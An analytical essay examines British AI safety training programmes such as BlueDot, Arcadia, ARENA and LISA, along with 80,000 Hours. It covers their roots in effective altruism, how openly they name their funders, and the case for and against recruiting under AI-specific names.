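Ford's best example is interpretability, which worried ARENA's organisers in 2023 because it took up so much of their course. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it misguided and blamed the opinions of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. Computational linguists complained that newcomers kept rediscovering their field's existing methods. If that's right, a closed culture measurably slows the field, because trainees spend months on problems that outsiders have already solved.

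One reader replied that most of the critique was "a few years out of date". This reader wrote that programmes had recruited mainly among rationalists and effective altruists before ChatGPT but now looked for outsiders, and that BlueDot was paying for advertisements on LinkedIn. Another pointed out that most MATS scholars publish at a major conference, and that the British government's AI Security Institute had run a £15 million grant scheme and a conference that brought in academics. A third, who runs an AI safety programme, agreed with Ford and thought the field didn't check its assumptions carefully enough. A fourth thought the field had to be insular to get anything done.

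Advertising on LinkedIn changes who applies, but not necessarily what happens to them afterwards. Ford returned to the subject in April 2026, in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, and called AI safety and effective altruism "deeply entangled". One reader replied that newcomers who don't share the "doom thinking" are "made to feel crazy or ostracized" once they join these organisations. Another agreed, and described people who take the courses, volunteer, finally get hired and still find the culture closed to them. Neither named an employer or a country, and people with bad experiences are more likely to write such comments. But the opinion they found compulsory was about catastrophe, which fits the British evidence on which part of the old culture has lasted.

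Agreement within the field may be weaker than it looks to a newcomer. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a researcher interviewed 17 experts about how advanced AI might go wrong and what to do about it. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more disagreement with the standard views than expected. These are probably the same 17 experts who, according to Ford, named insularity and overly theoretical arguments as the field's biggest mistakes. Ngo, who designed the first BlueDot syllabus, told the interviewer that the field had relied too much on fundraising and private deals, and that outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was acting on its stated motives or seeking power.

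## Does dropping the label hide anything, and was it a good trade?

Outsiders who want to know where these programmes came from will probably start with what their staff publish, and the programmes vary a lot in what they disclose. 80,000 Hours names its large donors, including the embarrassing ones, while BlueDot mentions neither the EA group it grew from nor its largest known funder.

### How the programmes describe themselves

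| Organisation | Where it describes itself | Effective altruism mentioned? | Main funder named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | About page, 2026 | No | No |
| Arcadia | Profile on a charity jobs site | Yes, as its inspiration | No |
| ARENA | Course announcement and 2026 report | No | Yes, in the report |
| LISA | Advertisement for a chief executive, 2025 | No | Only as one of several funders to approach |
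| 80,000 Hours | Donors page, 2026 | Only in donors' names | Yes, first in the list |

BlueDot Impact says it began in 2021 as "reading groups at the University of Cambridge". In its profile on a jobs website, it describes "a handful of us at Cambridge" who wanted to work on AI safety, found no courses and few people to talk to, and started reading groups.

None of this is plainly false, but it is misleading. EA Cambridge ran the 2021 course, and most of that summer's participants were outside Britain. A reader of the About page would imagine a few worried students in a college room, rather than the local group of an international movement. EA Cambridge is also missing from BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* and from a summary of the organisation's website, although in that summary BlueDot Impact does explain that it isn't the Canadian disease-tracking company or the note-taking app also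 called BlueDot.

The connection was easier to see among effective altruists. BlueDot announced its founding on the EA Forum, and the exhibitor list for a 2024 EA conference included BlueDot Impact under the heading "Effective Altruism Infrastructure". BlueDot may only have picked that heading from a menu, and its own text in the entry doesn't mention the movement.

BlueDot's About page also states that it has raised $71 million, without naming a donor. Open Philanthropy's four recorded grants, the largest of which is listed by Good Ventures, total about 43% of that.

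Arcadia Impact is more open about its past. In its profile on the jobs site, it says that its work is "inspired by that of the effective altruism movement" and that it prioritises problems that are large, neglected and solvable. Arcadia has since started Impact First, a project for students and people early in their careers. In a job advertisement, Impact First says that Arcadia originally supported "Effective Altruism student groups across London" and ran the LEAH office.

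Arcadia Impact's *LEAH Coworking Space* reports that, as the organisation focused its core programmes on AI safety, it handed that office to Impact First and renamed it the Impact First Coworking Space. Arcadia has now removed the last "EA" from its names, but it still tells job applicants about its EA origins.

ARENA and LISA have no EA parent organisation to leave out. When Fox announced ARENA's sixth run, he said its mission was to give people the skills, community and confidence they need to contribute to technical AI safety. ARENA thanked Coefficient Giving by name in its 2026 report. In its advertisement, LISA asked for experience of raising money from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and others. LISA didn't mention that Open Philanthropy already funded it, but it posted the advertisement on the EA Forum, where many readers would have known.

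80,000 Hours discloses the most about its money. Its *Our donors* page puts the total received by January 2026 at about £45 million, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving, and names the couple behind most of that money. It lists everyone else who has given over £25,000 by size of donation, apart from some who asked to be anonymous. The list includes the EA Infrastructure Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried (£100,000–400,000, before 2017) and his trading firm Alameda Research (£50,000–100,000, in 2018 and 2019). 80,000 Hours repeats the main disclosure in *Coefficient Giving*, its job-board page for the funder. This is a sensible place for it, because readers there may be about to apply to work for the funder that pays for the advice.

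### Leaving something out and hiding it

Anyone can trace BlueDot's history. The founders wrote about the Cambridge course on a public forum under their own names, the company register shows what EA Cambridge became, and the funder publishes its grants. This openness suggests they weren't trying to conceal the connection. But a reader has to suspect a link before looking for one, and a civil servant choosing a course on AI governance has no particular reason to search old posts on the EA Forum.

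Open Philanthropy probably also changed the category heading on its old grants when it renamed the programme. Good Ventures' *London Effective Altruism Hub* lists the November 2022 grant to the London group under "growing and empowering the EA community". Open Philanthropy's own page for the grant is almost identical, but lists it under the community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks. Both pages still describe the money as funding for effective altruism groups and for a coworking space for people on projects "related to effective altruism". But a researcher who counted Open Philanthropy's grants by category would underestimate how much EA work it supported in 2022.

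### Do AI safety groups recruit better?

The fullest argument for separate groups came in a 2023 EA Forum post by an American organiser who had run Stanford's EA group, then spent a year helping to set up AI safety groups in Boston, including one at MIT. There, the AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as the EA ones, for a similar amount of outreach. The gap was wider still among applicants with relevant backgrounds. About two dozen people who had done well in international competitions or had significant research experience took part in the AI programmes, and very few in the EA ones. Graduate students and professors were also easier to interest in a technical subject than in a moral movement.

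The organiser thought the pattern was similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, but gave no numbers. MIT is probably the best place for this argument, since so many people there like machine learning. The year also favoured AI, because ChatGPT came out partway through it. And a programme about AI differs from one about altruism in its content as well as its name, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

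The organiser admitted that applications are an early sign and that EA groups had a longer record. Many of the people the organiser expected to achieve most had joined EA first and moved to AI later. Data on what each kind of group's recruits are doing five years on would settle the question, but nobody seems to have published that for a British university. A programme could test the effect of the name alone by advertising one course under two descriptions and comparing who applies.

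FTX played a smaller part in the organiser's argument than one might expect. The scandal seemed to affect students' views of EA much less than feared, since most saw it as another cryptocurrency story. In a survey the organiser cited, only 20% of people who had heard of EA had also heard of FTX.

The organiser also had a reason that may worry critics. Paying student organisers, hiring large venues and renting offices can look strange when a group does it for "altruism", and less strange when the group is about AI. A group with an AI safety name therefore doesn't have to justify its spending as charity, which is convenient for the organisers and would also protect EA's reputation. But whether the money is well spent is a fair question under either name, and the new name makes people less likely to ask it.

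### Being honest about the subject

Supporters of separate courses also argue that such courses are more honest than a general introduction to doing good run by people who mostly hope to produce AI researchers. Six of the eight people in the 2023 working group thought much EA outreach understated its concern with existential risk.

Whether the argument holds for a particular group depends on how the organisers judge success. A general name is accurate if they are as pleased when a member goes into malaria research as when one joins an AI lab, but it misleads the people it attracts if they count only the second. One contributor to the 2023 forum thread *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* suspected the latter, and argued that if the Centre for Effective Altruism valued career changes into AI and was neutral about others, local organisers would concentrate on people suited to AI.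 Local organisers' records of which members they followed up would show whether this happened in Britain.

Readers can't tell from an accurate course title who runs the course, though. BlueDot's titles describe the subject very well, but its About page leaves out the parent group and the main known funder. Someone can accept the whole argument for naming courses after AI and still think the page should include that history.

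One could reply that nobody has to advertise their inspiration. Chad Varah, an English vicar, founded Samaritans, the British charity that listens to people in distress, and nobody thinks its volunteers should mention the Church of England when they answer a call. Many people also work on AI safety for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. The American organiser had the impression that a large portion of those working full-time on existential risk from AI, perhaps most, were not mainly motivated by concern for all people, present and future. If so, an EA label on a course would misdescribe many of the people in it.

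This argument is convincing about the course but much less so about the history. Samaritans doesn't bring up its founder's religion on calls, but it readily says that he was a vicar. Applicants to BlueDot don't need to see EA in the course title or the first lesson either, and one sentence in the timeline would be enough to cover the history.

### Would effective altruism be better off without AI safety?

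An effective altruist started the thread on EA and AI safety by saying, with a good deal of uncertainty, that they would prefer the two to grow into new fields "rather than into eachother". AI safety would grow among machine learning researchers, and EA through other causes and as a movement in its own right. EA would then be one of many sources of money and people for AI safety, roughly as it is for global health.

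Another contributor noted that effective altruists spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, well under 1% of the nearly $70 billion in total development assistance for health alone. If EA comes to feel like an AI movement, people who work on global health have plenty of other places to go, and the contributor had met some at EA Global conferences who weren't sure it was still for them. Someone considering a first conference, in Boston, had asked about this. The organisers estimated that 10% of attendees would focus on global health and development, and aimed to give those subjects about 15% of the content.

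That conference was American, but the thread also has one British example, which points the other way. A contributor met somebody at EA Global in London in 2023 who hadn't realised that AI safety would come up there until, after an AI safety fellowship, a friend or colleague suggested going. The contributor thought AI safety had probably missed chances to grow because it lacked a more separate identity. This is a single anecdote, but it's the most direct evidence in the discussion that an EA name could keep interested people away simply because they didn't know what it covered.

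Several contributors disliked the idea of separation, or at least saw a drawback. One, writing about what advanced AI might mean for animals, complained that AI safety considered only human interests when there were some 70,000 other species of vertebrate. Somebody trained only in AI safety would be less likely to think of that. In a related discussion, another effective altruist valued conferences as places where people with different causes still talked. Someone replied that AI safety people would keep coming to EA events, which has been true in London so far.

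### What happens to comparing causes

Critics of separation worry most that newcomers will stop learning to compare causes. BlueDot and ARENA don't teach it, and nothing in their publicity suggests they should. Whether the critics are right depends on whether people still learn it elsewhere.

A contributor to the 2023 thread usefully compared effective altruism to a university, where people learn what their options are, choose one, and leave. The university is still useful after they graduate. On that view, AI safety was always going to separate from effective altruism, and the separate courses are no loss as long as new people keep coming to effective altruism.

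That condition may be harder to meet than it sounds. A student worried about AI can now skip the EA groups where she would once have heard the case for malaria nets. If the AI courses attract the most able students first, as happened at MIT, fewer of them will compare causes, however healthy the EA groups are. On the other hand, the number of participants in EA's own programmes has been rising again, and Arcadia has kept a place for several causes in Impact First. Asking people who finish an AI course whether they had seriously considered another problem, and which one, would show how many skip the comparison.

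It isn't clear how much they lose by it. Someone who would have chosen AI anyway has saved a few weeks. People who would have done more good elsewhere lose out, and so does the field, which hears fewer objections from people who know the case for other causes. A reader of the American organiser's post called a switch to AI alone "putting all our eggs in one highly speculative basket" and asked what would become of EA if the case for AI safety looked weak in ten years. The reply was that the organiser had proposed moving only some extra effort, and that EA groups still existed.

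A related objection is that people who disown effective altruism discredit the ideas they still use. If a programme's founders chose AI because the problem was large and neglected, but avoid naming the movement that taught them to think this way, outsiders may assume that the movement's reasoning is flawed as well as its reputation. But none of the British programmes has publicly disowned effective altruism. BlueDot says nothing about it, Arcadia credits it and 80,000 Hours defends it. Showing that silence does harm would require evidence that people think worse of cost-effectiveness or concern for future generations after learning who kept quiet about them, and none seems to exist.

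### When outsiders find the links themselves

The press began to take an interest in 2023. In September, weeks before the British government hosted its AI safety summit, Politico reported that people and organisations linked to effective altruism were influencing Rishi Sunak's plans for AI. In October it described a similar network in Washington, where money from Open Philanthropy paid for fellows working on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies.

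Defenders have some good answers to this kind of report. A warning about AI isn't wrong because of who funded the person giving it. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, so reporters were describing arrangements that anyone could look up. And by autumn 2023 ministers were hearing similar warnings from eminent computer scientists who didn't need EA's money.

These answers address the accusation of a plot, but not the narrower complaint that some of these groups don't make their shared funding clear. Coefficient Giving pays for much of BlueDot, LISA, ARENA and 80,000 Hours, and for Transformer, which reports on them. An official who takes the course, visits the office and reads the newsletter may think that several independent people have reached the same conclusion. They may well have, but she can't judge that without knowing that they share a funder. Transformer discloses this in the relevant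 articles, and 80,000 Hours does so on its donors page. BlueDot's About page doesn't mention it, although BlueDot teaches the most people and its alumni include staff of the AI Security Institute.

Nobody has shown that a British official was misled in this way. Researchers could find out by asking graduates now in government whether they knew who had paid for their course, and whether knowing would have changed how they took it. It's plausible that most wouldn't care.

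Naming the courses after AI therefore looks like a better trade than leaving EA Cambridge and the funder off the About page. The AI names probably brought in people who would never have joined an EA group, though the best data on that are American, and they accurately described what people would study. The omission gains BlueDot much less, since few applicants are likely to turn down a free course over one line in a timeline, and a journalist could later report it. BlueDot could easily test whether the omission matters to applicants by showing half its visitors a version of the page with the missing line and counting how many from each half apply.
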